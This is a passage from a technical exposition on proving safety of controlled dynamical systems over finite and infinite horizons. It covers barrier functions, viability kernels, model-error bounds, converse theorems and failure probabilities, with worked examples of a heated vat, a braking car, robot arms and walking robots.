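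For the vat, U contains the states with x₁ ≥ 10, where x₁ is the egg's excess temperature in degrees. Consider starts in which neither the egg nor the element is below its target temperature. Both then stay at or above target, and we can try

B = x₁ + c·x₂ − 9.99.

The sum x₁ + c·x₂ adds to the egg's excess temperature all the warming that the element's stored heat could still cause. From the vat's equations,

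dB/dt = (−0.6·x₁ + c·x₂) − c·x₂ = −0.6·x₁ ≤ 0.

If the egg starts on target and the element starts 50 degrees too hot, then B = −1.99 with c = 8, so one line of algebra proves that the egg never reaches 70 °C. With c = 15, the same start has B = 5.01 and the proof fails, although the egg peaks at only 67 °C. When a barrier function fails to prove safety, the system may still be safe, just as it may be when an over-approximation overlaps U.

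Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a theorem that requires dB/dt ≤ 0 only where B = 0. This admits more functions, but the gradient of B must also be nonzero where B = 0. Let dx/dt = 1 and B = x³. At x = 0, dB/dt = 3x² = 0, so this inequality holds, yet the trajectory moves from negative to positive B. The gradient condition excludes such cases, and invariance then follows from a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s.

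If the system's equations are polynomials, software can search for a polynomial B that makes the expressions in the conditions sums of squares, which cannot be negative. For polynomials of fixed degree, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Kaynama (2012) points out in *Scalable Techniques for the Computation of Viable and Reachable Sets* that the search may still fail on a safe system, even a simple stable linear one. Converse theorems give conditions under which a barrier function must exist. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* adapts the method to random systems, where it bounds the probability of reaching U.

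### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions also help the controller to choose its inputs. By convention the sign is reversed, so that h(x) ≥ 0 marks the safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state x some available input gives

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = k·h with k > 0. If the controller always picks an input that satisfies the inequality, then

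d/dt [h · exp(kt)] = (dh/dt + k·h) · exp(kt) ≥ 0,

so h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) · exp(−kt). A trajectory that starts in the safe set may approach the boundary but cannot cross it.

An earlier version of the barrier condition required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. If h is 70 minus the egg's temperature, the controller can then never warm the egg. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) explains that the older condition makes every smaller set of the form h ≥ constant invariant, while the newer one, dh/dt ≥ −kh, guarantees invariance only for the safe set itself. With k = 0.1 per minute, the newer condition lets the egg warm by up to 1 degree a minute at 60 °C, but only 0.1 degrees a minute at 69 °C.

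The inequality can be used to filter the inputs of an existing controller. At each moment, the filter changes the controller's proposed input as little as possible to satisfy the inequality. Ames and colleagues also combine the inequality with a Lyapunov condition for convergence. When no input satisfies both, their controller relaxes the convergence condition and keeps the safety inequality.

They also point out that if a model error takes the state outside the safe set, the state converges back to it. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the inequality forces h to rise. This limiting guarantee is useful for the vat's temperature, but it can't help an egg that has already set.

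The method fails if no available input satisfies the inequality. If the egg is at 69 °C and the element is very hot, the egg warms faster than 0.1 degrees a minute even with the power off. The function "70 minus the egg's temperature" is therefore not a control barrier function for the vat, although it describes the unsafe set correctly.

### Safe for one second, but too late to brake

A car travels at 20 m/s toward a wall 30 m ahead. The road is too narrow to steer round the wall, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². In one second the car covers 20 m without braking and 17.5 m with full braking. It does not reach the wall in either case, so "the car is safe for one second" is a correct finite-horizon guarantee.

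However, the collision is already unavoidable when the one-second guarantee begins. A car at speed v with braking rate r needs a distance of v²/(2r) to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 m. Under full braking it covers 20t − 2.5t² metres in t seconds, so it hits the wall 30 m away at t = 2, still moving at 10 m/s.

The gap that the car needs depends on the horizon:

| Time T | Smallest gap at which full braking avoids a collision before T |
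|---|---|
| 1 second | 17.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 30 m |
| 3 seconds | 37.5 m |
| 4 seconds or more | 40 m |

The required gap does not grow for horizons longer than four seconds, because the car has stopped by then. For any shorter horizon, there is a range of gaps for which the guarantee holds but the car is certain to crash after the horizon ends.

Fraichard describes an inevitable collision state, a concept he and Asama introduced in 2004, as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does. *A Short Paper About Motion Safety* evaluates several navigation schemes used on real robots and concludes that all of them could end up in such states.

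*Dual Stress* (2026) measures how close a vehicle is to a state in which braking can no longer prevent a collision. It divides the deceleration the vehicle needs by the maximum its brakes can deliver. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs to decelerate at 4 m/s² to stop before a wall 50 m away. If its brakes can deliver 5 m/s², the ratio is 0.8. The ratio rises to 1 at 40 m and 1.33 at 30 m. A collision alarm is useful only if it sounds before the ratio passes 1, and *Dual Stress* requires it to sound at least a tenth of a second before then.

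### Viability kernels

The viability kernel of the safe region is the set of states from which some choice of inputs keeps the system out of U forever. For the car, it contains the states with a gap of at least v²/(2r), if we count stopping with the bumper just touching the wall as safe. If a controller keeps the car in the viability kernel, a collision never becomes inevitable.

Backward reachability can be used to compute the kernel. The states outside the kernel are those from which every input leads into U at some time, as with the boat and the rapids. Kaynama explains that any error in approximating the kernel must leave states out rather than let extra ones in. If software wrongly includes a gap of 38 m at 20 m/s, the controller may accept it and then be unable to stop. If it wrongly excludes a gap of 42 m, the car only brakes earlier than it has to. Backward calculations on a grid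 become impractical beyond three or four variables, so Kaynama builds the kernel of larger linear systems from many calculations with ellipsoids, which need less computation.

In traffic, the kernel also depends on what other drivers might do. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) considers a robot car that meets a human driver, and runs the backward calculation until the result stops changing. It sorts human driving into six modes and assigns each mode a range of accelerations and turns narrower than the human's car could physically produce. This shrinks the set of states the robot car must avoid, but the guarantee holds only if the human stays within the predicted range.

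*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the distances that cars must keep from the car ahead under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. The rules assume that a car behaves as badly as they allow during a response time and only then brakes. A machine-checked proof confirms that these distances prevent collisions, and a further analysis shows that any shorter distance can allow a collision.

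### Plans that end in a safe state

A designer may not need to compute the whole kernel if the controller always has a safe fallback. Many controllers plan a short time ahead, carry out the beginning of the plan and then plan again. To make such a controller safe for all time, a designer can require every plan to end in a terminal set, which is an invariant set outside U where a known backup controller can keep the system. For the car, the terminal set consists of the states in which it is at rest and has not hit the wall.

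Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the wall is 50 m ahead, and the controller makes a new plan every half second. The plan "continue for half a second, then brake to a stop" uses 10 + 40 = 50 m, so the controller accepts it. Half a second later the wall is 40 m away, but the same plan would still need 50 m, so the controller rejects it and carries out the rest of the old plan, which stops the car at the wall. In general, the controller either finds a new safe plan or finishes the old one and hands over to the backup controller. By induction, the system never enters U, even though each plan covers at most a few seconds.

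*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) proves a result of this kind. Its controller checks the predicted trajectory up to time T and requires the final state to lie in the set that the backup controller keeps invariant. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems* (2026) extends the approach to systems whose rate of change does not depend linearly on the input, a dependence that the theory of Ames and colleagues assumes.

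A sufficiently long horizon can replace the terminal set. For a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, the horizon must cover the four seconds it takes to stop, plus the time until the next plan. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) likewise chooses a robot's planning horizon from its greatest braking distance. By contrast, *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (2023) notes that a planned speed can avoid collisions up to T but cause one just afterward. It adds a penalty for plans that end close to a collision, but the planner may still choose such a plan if the alternatives score worse.

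Kaynama gives an example of planning without an adequate condition on the end of the plan. An anaesthesia controller set a patient's infusion rate by planning ahead, with limits on both the rate and the drug's concentration. During 90 minutes of surgery on a highly responsive patient, the controller reached a state from which no plan satisfied all the limits. It then relaxed the limit on concentration and exceeded it for nearly 20 minutes.

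Engineers can also build a control barrier function from a fallback manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest safety margin that the system would have at any later time if it began the fallback in state x. For a car whose fallback is full braking, the smallest margin is the gap left when it stops:

h = gap − v²/(2r).

If the controller sets the acceleration to u, this function changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/r), which is zero under full braking. Full braking therefore always satisfies the inequality inside the safe set. With k = 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s may coast when the wall is 60 m away, must brake at 2.5 m/s² at 50 m, and must brake at the full 5 m/s² at 40 m.

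Simulating or testing the fallback for a limited time covers later times only if the manoeuvre ends in a state that remains safe. Four seconds are enough for a car braking in front of a wall, but a stationary car may not be safe on a motorway. In *PassAvoid*, a navigation method for robots with a limited field of view, Fraichard and Bouraine settle for "passive motion safety", which guarantees that the robot will be at rest if a collision is inevitable. They consider it generally impossible to guarantee that no collision will ever occur in an unknown environment with moving objects.

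### Errors in the model

A proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the two agree. Suppose that, in every state, the real rate of change differs from the modelled one by at most d, which here stands for a constant. Suppose also that the model has Lipschitz constant L, so that its rates of change at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Let z(t) be the distance between the real and modelled states after both start at the same point. The model's error adds at most d to the rate at which they separate, and their existing separation adds at most L·z:

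dz/dt ≤ L·z + d.

Multiplying by exp(−Lt) gives d/dt [z · exp(−Lt)] ≤ d · exp(−Lt), and integrating from z(0) = 0 to time T gives

z(T) ≤ (d/L) · (exp(LT) − 1).

With d = 0.01 and L = 1, the state error is at most 0.017 at T = 1, 1.5 at T = 5 and 220 at T = 10. The error equals the bound at every moment if the model is dx/dt = x, the real system is dx/dt = x + 0.01, and both start at zero.

A proof that the modelled trajectory stays at least 1 unit away from U therefore covers the real system up to about T = 4.6. A model ten times as accurate extends this to only 6.9. When errors grow exponentially, each tenfold improvement in the model's accuracy adds the same amount to the horizon, here about 2.3 units of time.

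Many controlled systems behave much better than this, because the Lipschitz constant measures how fast rates change without distinguishing attraction from repulsion. The models dx/dt = x and dx/dt = −x both have L = 1. If the distance between any two modelled trajectories shrinks at a rate of at least b, the inequality becomes

dz/dt ≤ −b·z + d,

so z(T) ≤ (d/b) · (1 − exp(−bT)), which never exceeds d/b. For dx/dt = −x with d = 0.01, the error stays below 0.01 for ever, although the Lipschitz bound at T = 10 is 220.

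A stable linear system that first moves away from equilibrium also has a bounded error, but the bound is M·d/b. For the vat with c = 24, M is about 60 and b is 0.6, so the bound is about 100 times d. A constant error of 0.01 in the element's equation would eventually leave the egg 0.4 degrees off target.

The reply based on contraction is convincing for temperatures and speeds, but less so for permanent damage. Two eggs that peak at 69.9 °C and 70.1 °C may have almost the same temperature throughout, but only the second sets. A small error near the threshold for irreversible harm can make a permanent difference even if the rest of the state converges. The proof must therefore show that the modelled temperature stays below 70 °C by more than the error bound.

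A designer can also include the model's error in the proof as a bounded disturbance. For reachable sets, this means adding all the states that the disturbance could produce. Prajna and Jadbabaie require dB/dt ≤ 0 for every permitted disturbance, so a barrier function, if one exists, proves safety for all time without an error term that grows with the horizon. Allowing for the disturbance shrinks the set of permitted initial states. For instance, if the car's brakes might deliver only 4 m/s², it must keep 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s instead of 40 m.

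Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, reduce this cost by measuring the system as it runs. They design shields, programs that override a learning agent's actions unless a proof shows them to be safe. One example is a train that must stop before a point e. With position x, speed v and braking rate r, its shield keeps the train in the invariant set

x + v²/(2r) ≤ e.

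The agent may accelerate only if the train could still stop in time after accelerating until the next decision. If the agent decides every half second, a vehicle at 20 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s² travels 10.25 m while accelerating and 44.1 m while braking, so it needs about 54 m in total.

If the braking rate is uncertain, Feng and colleagues use the lowest value their current bounds allow. As measurements tighten these bounds, the shield permits higher speeds and shorter gaps. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. Feng and colleagues contrast their approach, which proves the invariant in advance, with methods that analyse each action as the system runs, most of which guarantee safety only over a bounded horizon.

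An all-time proof needs a model that stays valid for all time, including the bounds on its errors. A proof that assumes a braking rate of 5 m/s² covers a new car on a dry road, but it no longer applies after the brakes wear or the road freezes. Fraichard likewise says that his guarantee of absolute safety assumed an accurate model of the future up to the appropriate time horizon. A proof for the next four seconds needs the model to hold only for those four seconds, and an engineer can check the brakes and the road before relying on it again. If the car is parked off the road when the four seconds end, its continued safety no longer depends on how fast it can brake.

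## Theorems that turn a convergence claim into a finite-horizon claim

A proof of stability often establishes more than convergence. It usually relies on a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every trajectory. Because V cannot rise, a trajectory that starts in the level set {x : V(x) ≤ v} never leaves it. If this set does not overlap the unsafe set U, the proof also shows that the trajectory never enters U. The function V − v is then a barrier function, and *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) calls this use of a Lyapunov function straightforward.

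### Level sets for the vat

For the vat, with x₁ and x₂ as the excess temperatures of the egg and the element, a simple candidate is

V = x₁² + q·x₂².

From the vat's equations,

dV/dt = −1.2·x₁² + 2c·x₁x₂ − 2q·x₂²,

which is negative away from the origin if q > c²/2.4. For c = 8 we can take q = 27. If the egg starts on target and the element 50 degrees too hot, then V = 27, whereas every state in U has x₁ ≥ 10 and so V ≥ 100. The egg therefore never reaches 70 °C. The same argument works for c = 15 with q = 94, although the linear barrier function x₁ + c·x₂ − 9.99 failed there.

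With c = 20, the egg's temperature peaks at 69.3 °C and the egg survives, but the argument fails because q must now exceed 166, so the level set through the start extends to x₁ = 12.9 and overlaps U. Adding an x₁x₂ term to V hardly helps. The best quadratic function proves safety from this start only for c up to about 15.7, while the egg survives for c up to about 21.5. Meng, Li and colleagues report the objection that such level-set conditions can be too conservative (*Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints*, 2020).

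Some convergence proofs give no level set, such as the proof for Vinograd's system, which has no Lyapunov function. The eigenvalue test implies that a stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function, but an engineer must still compute one and compare its level sets with U.

An exponential bound does not help if its constant M is unknown or too large. With c = 24, the largest possible amplification M₀ is about 11.2, so M₀ · d(0) is below 10 only if the system starts within 0.89 of equilibrium. The bound therefore cannot guarantee the safety of an egg that starts 5 degrees too warm with the element on target, even though that egg only cools.

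### Cutting an infinite check short

A known rate of convergence helps even when no level set fits, because it gives a time after which the trajectory is certain to stay near the equilibrium. The engineer only has to check the trajectory up to that time.

Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, apply this idea to robots that learn a movement from a few demonstrations. The learned policy is a function f that gives a velocity for every position, and the robot follows dx/dt = f(x) to its target x\*. The demonstrations do not include the obstacles that the robot will meet later. Let h(x) be the robot's clearance from an obstacle, negative inside it. The truncation lemma makes three assumptions:

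- Every trajectory converges to x\*, the only equilibrium.
- For each start x there is a computable time T(x) after which the trajectory stays within a distance η of x\*.
- The clearance h is positive everywhere within η of x\*.

Let m(x) be the smallest value of h along the trajectory from x between time 0 and time T(x). The lemma is that m(x) ≥ 0 exactly when the trajectory avoids the obstacle for all time. If the trajectory always avoids the obstacle, then it does so until T(x), so m(x) ≥ 0. Conversely, if m(x) ≥ 0, the trajectory avoids the obstacle until T(x), and from then on the robot is within η of its target, where the clearance is positive.

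If the policy is exponentially stable, the bound M · exp(−bt) · d(0) falls to η at

T = (1/b) · ln(M · d(0)/η).

The trajectory must stay near x\* after T(x), because it can come near x\* and then leave. In the vat with c = 24, every state within 5 of equilibrium is outside U, and the trajectory starts at such a state, (0, 1). A check that ended when the trajectory first came within 5 of equilibrium would end immediately and miss the peak of 71.2 °C.

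M₀ gives a correct stopping rule for this vat. Once the state is within 10/11.2, or about 0.89, of equilibrium, it can never again be 10 away. The engineer can therefore simulate the vat from (0, 1) until the distance falls below 0.89, at about t = 7, or seventy minutes. Convergence ensures that the simulation will end, but the engineer needs the rate to know how long to run it. With b = 0.6 and M = 60, the formula gives T = ln(6)/0.6, or about 3, so thirty minutes are enough. Either simulation is long enough to show that the egg sets.

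| c | Upper bound from the level set of x₁² + q·x₂² | Actual peak | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.2 °C | 63.7 °C | 12 |
| 15 | 69.7 °C | 67.0 °C | 22 |
| 20 | 72.9 °C | 69.3 °C | 27 |
| 24 | 75.5 °C | 71.2 °C | 30 |

For c = 20, the level set cannot establish safety, but checking 27 minutes of the trajectory is enough to prove that the egg is safe for all time. A large M also weakens this method less than it weakens the direct bound M · d(0), because multiplying M by ten lengthens the check by only ln(10)/0.6, or 38 minutes. A slow rate has a larger effect, since halving b doubles T.

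Each check covers a single initial state. To cover a set of initial states, the engineer can compute the reachable set up to the largest T. For random systems, *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) bounds the probability of a failure after time T by a quantity that shrinks exponentially as T grows. Adding a bound on the probability of failure before T gives a bound on the probability of failure at any time.

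### Tests on a robot arm

Vats and colleagues prove that the states with m(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set outside the obstacle that is invariant under the learned policy. They then use m as a barrier function in a filter, which adds to the robot's velocity the smallest correction that satisfies

dm/dt ≥ −k·m, with k > 0.

Without a correction, m never falls along a trajectory, because it is a minimum taken over less and less of the path. The filter therefore does nothing while m is positive, even if the robot passes close to the obstacle. A filter on the current clearance h may correct a robot that would have missed the obstacle anyway. In a simulation of a spiral path that just misses an obstacle, the filter on m never intervened, while the filter on h intervened in 4% of time steps. A third method, which bends the robot's velocity around obstacles, intervened in 28%.

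If m is negative, the robot is on course to hit the obstacle. The inequality then makes m rise toward zero but doesn't limit how long this takes, so the robot might hit the obstacle before m reaches zero. In one version of the filter, Vats and colleagues add the corresponding inequality for h, which keeps the robot outside the obstacle while m is negative.

This combined filter also prevents a failure of convergence. When a robot heads straight at an obstacle, a filter on h alone keeps it safe but can stop it permanently at the surface. At such a point m is negative, so standing still violates the inequality for m, and the robot has to slide along the surface.

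On a Franka robot arm, the researchers compared the filter on m with one on h in three tasks: pouring, putting a bottle on a shelf and laying down an upright plate. The obstacle was a sphere of radius 5 cm with a safety buffer around it. The filter on m began its corrections 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, while the filter on h began only about 0.1 seconds before. The filter on m also moved the arm more smoothly. Its jerk was about a quarter of that under the filter on h in the pouring task, but only 8% lower in the plate task, where it was also active for more of the time (21% against 14%).

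Neither filter allowed a collision, so these tests show a difference in timing and smoothness but not in safety. The arm also avoided a sphere that a person moved into its path. The lemma does not cover that case, because it assumes the obstacle stays where it was when the robot computed m. For policies based on one type of neural network, a second network estimates m, and an overestimate could let a collision go undetected.

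### When a certificate must exist

The quadratic functions fail for the vat with c = 20, but another Lyapunov function must succeed. Meng and colleagues prove this for any asymptotically stable equilibrium outside a closed unsafe set U, under a mild smoothness condition on the system. If every trajectory from a set W of starts converges to the equilibrium without entering U, there is a smooth function V on an open region D with these properties:

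- D contains W and the equilibrium and does not overlap U.
- V is zero only at the equilibrium and tends to infinity at the edge of D.
- dV/dt ≤ −V throughout D.

Conversely, such a function proves both safety and stability. V never increases, so the trajectory cannot approach the edge of D, and it converges because V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0)) · exp(−t). D can be the set of all initial states from which the system converges safely. The theorem also allows for bounded disturbances. The proof does not show how to find V, which Meng and colleagues acknowledge as a clear limitation.

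Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, also point out that a controller that uses V to choose its inputs is not well defined at the edge of the safe set, because V is infinite there.

Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025), in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, construct a function without this defect for a bounded safe set with the equilibrium in its interior. They start from a Lyapunov function and a barrier function that are strictly compatible, meaning that at each point of the safe set's boundary, a single input can both reduce the Lyapunov function and push the state inward. From these they derive a safe, stabilizing controller. They then rescale a Lyapunov function for the resulting system along each trajectory so that its value is 1 where the trajectory crosses the boundary. The new function W is finite,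 and the set {x : W(x) ≤ 1} is exactly the safe set.

Conversely, if no single function of this kind exists, every pair of Lyapunov and barrier functions has some state where no input satisfies both conditions with a margin. A controller that relaxes convergence when the two conditions conflict, such as that of Ames and colleagues, may then have to relax it whichever pair the designer chooses.

Such a conflict arises when the unsafe set has a bounded piece, such as a pillar in the middle of a floor. Mestres and Cortés show that neither a single function nor a strictly compatible pair exists in this case. A robot behind the pillar must pass it on the left or on the right. If the robot's velocity varies continuously with its position, it stops or hits the pillar from some starting position between those from which it goes left and those from which it goes right. This is consistent with the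 theorem of Meng and colleagues, because their region D excludes the starting positions from which the robot fails. Vats and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the side on which the robot passes, which makes its velocity jump where the two routes meet.

### Safe systems without a continuous barrier function

For safety alone, *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) proves that every robustly safe differential equation, meaning one that stays safe under small disturbances, has a barrier function. Ratschan builds this function from a set of states that the system can reach in finite time.

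A system that is safe but not robustly safe may have no continuous barrier function that depends on the state alone. Maghenem and Sanfelice, in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, give an example in the plane. The state circles the origin, and its distance r from the origin changes at the rate

dr/dt = (r²/2) · sin²(1/r).

The rate is zero at r = 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, so a state on one of these circles stays on it. A state between two neighbouring circles spirals away from the inner one toward the outer one. Let the origin be the only permitted start, and let U contain every other point. The system is safe because the origin is an equilibrium.

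Suppose a continuous barrier function B exists. A trajectory can start arbitrarily close to the inner circle and later come arbitrarily close to the outer one. Since B never increases along the trajectory, B is no larger on the outer circle than on the inner one. The same is true of each smaller pair of circles, so B on any circle is no larger than its limit at the origin, which is at most zero. But every circle lies in U, where B must be positive, so no such B exists.

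Maghenem and Sanfelice solve the problem by letting B depend on time. They follow the trajectories that lead to x backward for t units of time, and define B(t, x) as the smallest distance between these trajectories and the set X₀ of permitted starts. If the system is safe and x is in U, none of these trajectories came from X₀, so B(t, x) > 0. B never increases along a trajectory, because the stretch of past it covers grows with t and still includes everything it covered before. In the example, a point at r = 0.2 lies just outside the circle of radius 1/(2π), about 0.159. At this point, B falls from 0.2 toward the circle's radius as t grows but never reaches it.

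Under mild conditions, a system is safe for all time exactly when such a time-varying function B exists. Each value of B depends on a finite stretch of time, so this theorem expresses an all-time guarantee in terms of reachable sets over finite horizons of every length.

The example has little bearing on engineered systems, since the slightest disturbance would move its state into U. For a real system with any margin against disturbances, Ratschan's theorem is more relevant.

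### Demanding both properties

A designer can also write safety and convergence into one requirement. Gong, Li and Herbert (2025), in *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets*, note that the standard form of reachability analysis gives no guarantee after its time horizon or after the system first reaches its goal. They ask for the starts from which a controller can do all of the following, whatever the permitted disturbances:

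- reach each target within a stated interval;
- avoid some obstacles during stated intervals and others for ever;
- converge to a chosen point, or to the smallest region around it in which the controller can hold the system.

One of their examples, with an added obstacle U, shows how the last requirement reduces the set of starting states. Let dx/dt = x + u, where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1, and let U contain every x ≥ 3. From x = 1.5, the state enters U by t = 1.39 even under the best choice, u = −1. From x = 1, the controller can hold the state still forever but cannot bring it to zero. The state can converge to zero only if it starts strictly between −1 and 1.

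Gong and colleagues compute, for each requirement, which inputs are admissible in each state at each time, and then follow the system forward using only those inputs. Their method includes only starting states that would succeed, though it may miss some of them.

Meng and colleagues study a similar requirement, reach-avoid-stay, in which the system must enter a target set by some finite time and remain there while avoiding U. They prove that a system that meets this requirement under all disturbances up to some size is stable and safe under disturbances of any smaller maximum size. It may not be stable at the full size. Their example is dx/dt = −x + x² + d, with d between −0.25 and 0.25. The target runs from −0.25 to 0.5, and U begins at 0.6. Under the largest disturbance, dx/dt = (x − 0.5)², so a state below 0.5 approaches 0.5 but never passes it, while a state even slightly above 0.5 drifts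 into U. Every trajectory that starts between −1 and −0.9 still meets the requirement.

### Settling by a deadline

Some controllers guarantee the time by which a system settles. According to Bingöl, fixed-time stability means that one bound on the settling time covers every start. For instance, if dV/dt ≤ −√V − V², then V reaches zero within 3 units of time, however large it was. In predefined-time stability, the designer chooses this bound. Prescribed-time control builds a deadline T into the controller, often by running an ordinary control law on an accelerating clock:

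dx/dt = −k·T·x/(T − t), which gives x(t) = x(0) · ((T − t)/T)^(kT).

A faster clock changes when the system reaches each state, but not which states it reaches. Suppose a designer could speed up the whole vat this way, with c = 24 and a thirty-minute deadline. The egg would be back at 60 °C on time, but it would still peak at 71.2 °C, at about minute 10 instead of minute 13.

A deadline can even force an excursion. A cart that starts at rest one unit from its target and settles within T must at some moment reach a speed of at least 1/T. The cascade of Sussmann and Kokotovic is a more extreme case. It satisfies 1/x(t)² = 1/x(0)² + t + y₁(t) − y₁(0), where y₁ is the cart's position and x is the variable that its velocity drives. Suppose x starts at 1 and the cart at 2. If any controller settled the cart at its target, y₁ = 0, at a time T < 1, the right-hand side would then equal T − 1, which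 is negative, so x would already have become infinite.

The level sets of the Lyapunov function used to prove a deadline may also limit the excursion, but the engineer has to compare them with U separately. Bingöl finds that in a real controller, actuator limits and sampled measurements can delay or remove the deadline, and that estimation errors often mean the system only gets near the target instead of settling exactly on it.

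Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, set a deadline for a system that starts outside its safe set, where h < 0. Their controller aims for a margin r > 0 inside the set by requiring dh/dt ≥ k·(r − h). The system is back in the set by time T if

r ≥ (r − h(0)) · exp(−kT).

Suppose the factory wants to keep the egg below 65 °C, and the egg is at 68 °C, so h(0) = −3. With r = 1 degree and T = 10 minutes, k must be at least ln(4)/10, or 0.139 per minute. The egg may stay above 65 °C for the full ten minutes, but the inequality keeps it from getting warmer than 68 °C. At the start, the controller has to cool the egg by 4k, or about 0.55 degrees a minute. If the equipment cannot cool it that fast, no input satisfies the inequality. Li and colleagues therefore derive a condition that lets a designer check the input limits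 in advance.

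## Probability theorems: stationary distributions and the chance of a first failure

A proof that assumes bounded disturbances does not cover a disturbance larger than the bound. Many common models of noise, including the normal distribution, have no largest disturbance. Under such noise, a vat that runs forever will almost certainly ruin its egg at some point, but an engineer can still calculate the probability of that happening within a shift or a year.

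### A constant risk at every step

Take a machine that destroys itself with probability p at each step, whatever happened before. It survives T steps with probability

(1 − p)^T,

which is close to exp(−pT) when p is small. For p = 0.0001, this is 0.90 at 1,000 steps and 0.37 at 10,000. For p = 0.01, it is already down to 0.00004 at 1,000 steps.

The machine has two states, "working" and "destroyed", and "destroyed" is absorbing, which means that the machine never leaves it. If a stationary distribution π gives probability π₁ to "working", the condition πP = π requires

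π₁ · (1 − p) = π₁.

For every positive p, this implies π₁ = 0. The only stationary distribution puts all its probability on "destroyed", and the distribution of the machine's state converges to it from any starting state. A controller that usually destroys the machine within an hour has the same limiting distribution as one that usually keeps it working for a thousand years, so we cannot use the limiting distribution to rank a good controller above a bad one.

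The mean time to failure can rank them. Let m be the mean number of steps until destruction. The machine takes one step, after which it is still working with probability 1 − p and expects another m steps, so

m = 1 + (1 − p) · m, which gives m = 1/p.

For p = 0.0001, the mean time to failure is 10,000 steps, but about 63% of such machines fail sooner, and 1% fail within the first 100 steps. The mean determines the risk over a given period only if the risk per step is constant. A machine that always breaks at step 10,000 has the same mean as one that breaks at the first step half the time and at step 19,999 otherwise.

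### Behaviour before the failure

Most systems pass through many states before they fail, some more dangerous than others. Consider again the vat that drifts above 65 °C with probability 0.01 each minute and returns with probability 0.5. Suppose that in each minute above 65 °C the egg also has a probability of 0.001 of setting, and remains above 65 °C without setting with probability 0.499. Write m₁ for the mean time until the egg sets from the normal band and m₂ for the mean time from above 65 °C. Then

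m₁ = 1 + 0.99·m₁ + 0.01·m₂
m₂ = 1 + 0.5·m₁ + 0.499·m₂,

and the solution is m₁ = 51,100 minutes and m₂ = 51,000. The two are almost equal because a hot vat usually cools long before its egg sets.

The stationary distribution of this vat puts all its probability on "set". A quasi-stationary distribution φ describes the system while it still works:

φ(x) = the limit, as t → ∞, of P(x(t) = x, given no failure by time t).

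Here φ assigns a probability of about 2% to "above 65 °C", much as the stationary distribution did when the egg could not set. The risk per minute is then 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.00002, and the chance that the egg sets during an eight-hour shift is about 0.9%. The quasi-stationary distribution is therefore useful for finite horizons even though it is a limit, provided that the influence of the starting state fades much faster than the system fails. In this vat, that influence roughly halves every minute, while a failure takes about 35 days on average.

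Physicists call such a system metastable. It behaves for a long time as if it were stable and then leaves for good.

### Walking robots that always fall

In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) use simulated walkers to show that a robot walking on rough ground is metastable. They draw the slope or height of the ground at random for each step and treat "fallen" as an absorbing state. If a fall is possible from every state, perhaps after several steps, the stationary distribution puts all the probability on "fallen". They therefore compare walkers by the mean number of steps before a fall.

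The method divides the robot's states into a fine grid and computes a table of transition probabilities. One eigenvalue of the table is always 1 and belongs to the fallen state. The next largest, λ₂, gives the probability that a robot already walking for some time survives one more step, so the mean number of steps before a fall is about 1/(1 − λ₂).

Byl and Tedrake's simplest model is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, which rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. On a constant slope of 8°, every wheel that starts rolling downhill settles at the same speed. If the slope varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1.5°, λ₂ is 0.999998446 and the wheel takes about 640,000 steps on average before it stops. The chance that it stops within the first 1,000 steps is about 0.16%, and within the first million about 79%. The next eigenvalue is about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed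 roughly halves with each step. They also found that most failures come suddenly from ordinary speeds, not after a gradual slowdown, so an alarm that sounds only when the wheel is already slow would miss most of them.

Two of their walkers, which have a pair of stiff legs and no motors, differ only in mass distribution. On a smooth slope of 4°, each converges to a steady gait from a region of starting states. If the slope varies by 0.5°, the first takes 180,000 steps on average before it falls and the second about 20. A designer could not predict this difference from either the convergence result for smooth ground or the stationary distribution for rough ground.

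Byl and Tedrake then added a motor at the hip and a push from the toe, and optimized the controller for the mean number of steps before a fall. On ground whose height varies by 1 cm per step, a controller given only the statistics of the ground averaged about 76 steps. One also given the height of the next step averaged about 12,000. A walk of 100 steps would succeed about 27% of the time with the first controller and 99% with the second. When the height varied by only 0.5 cm per step, the means rose to about 10,000 steps for the first and more than a billion for the second.

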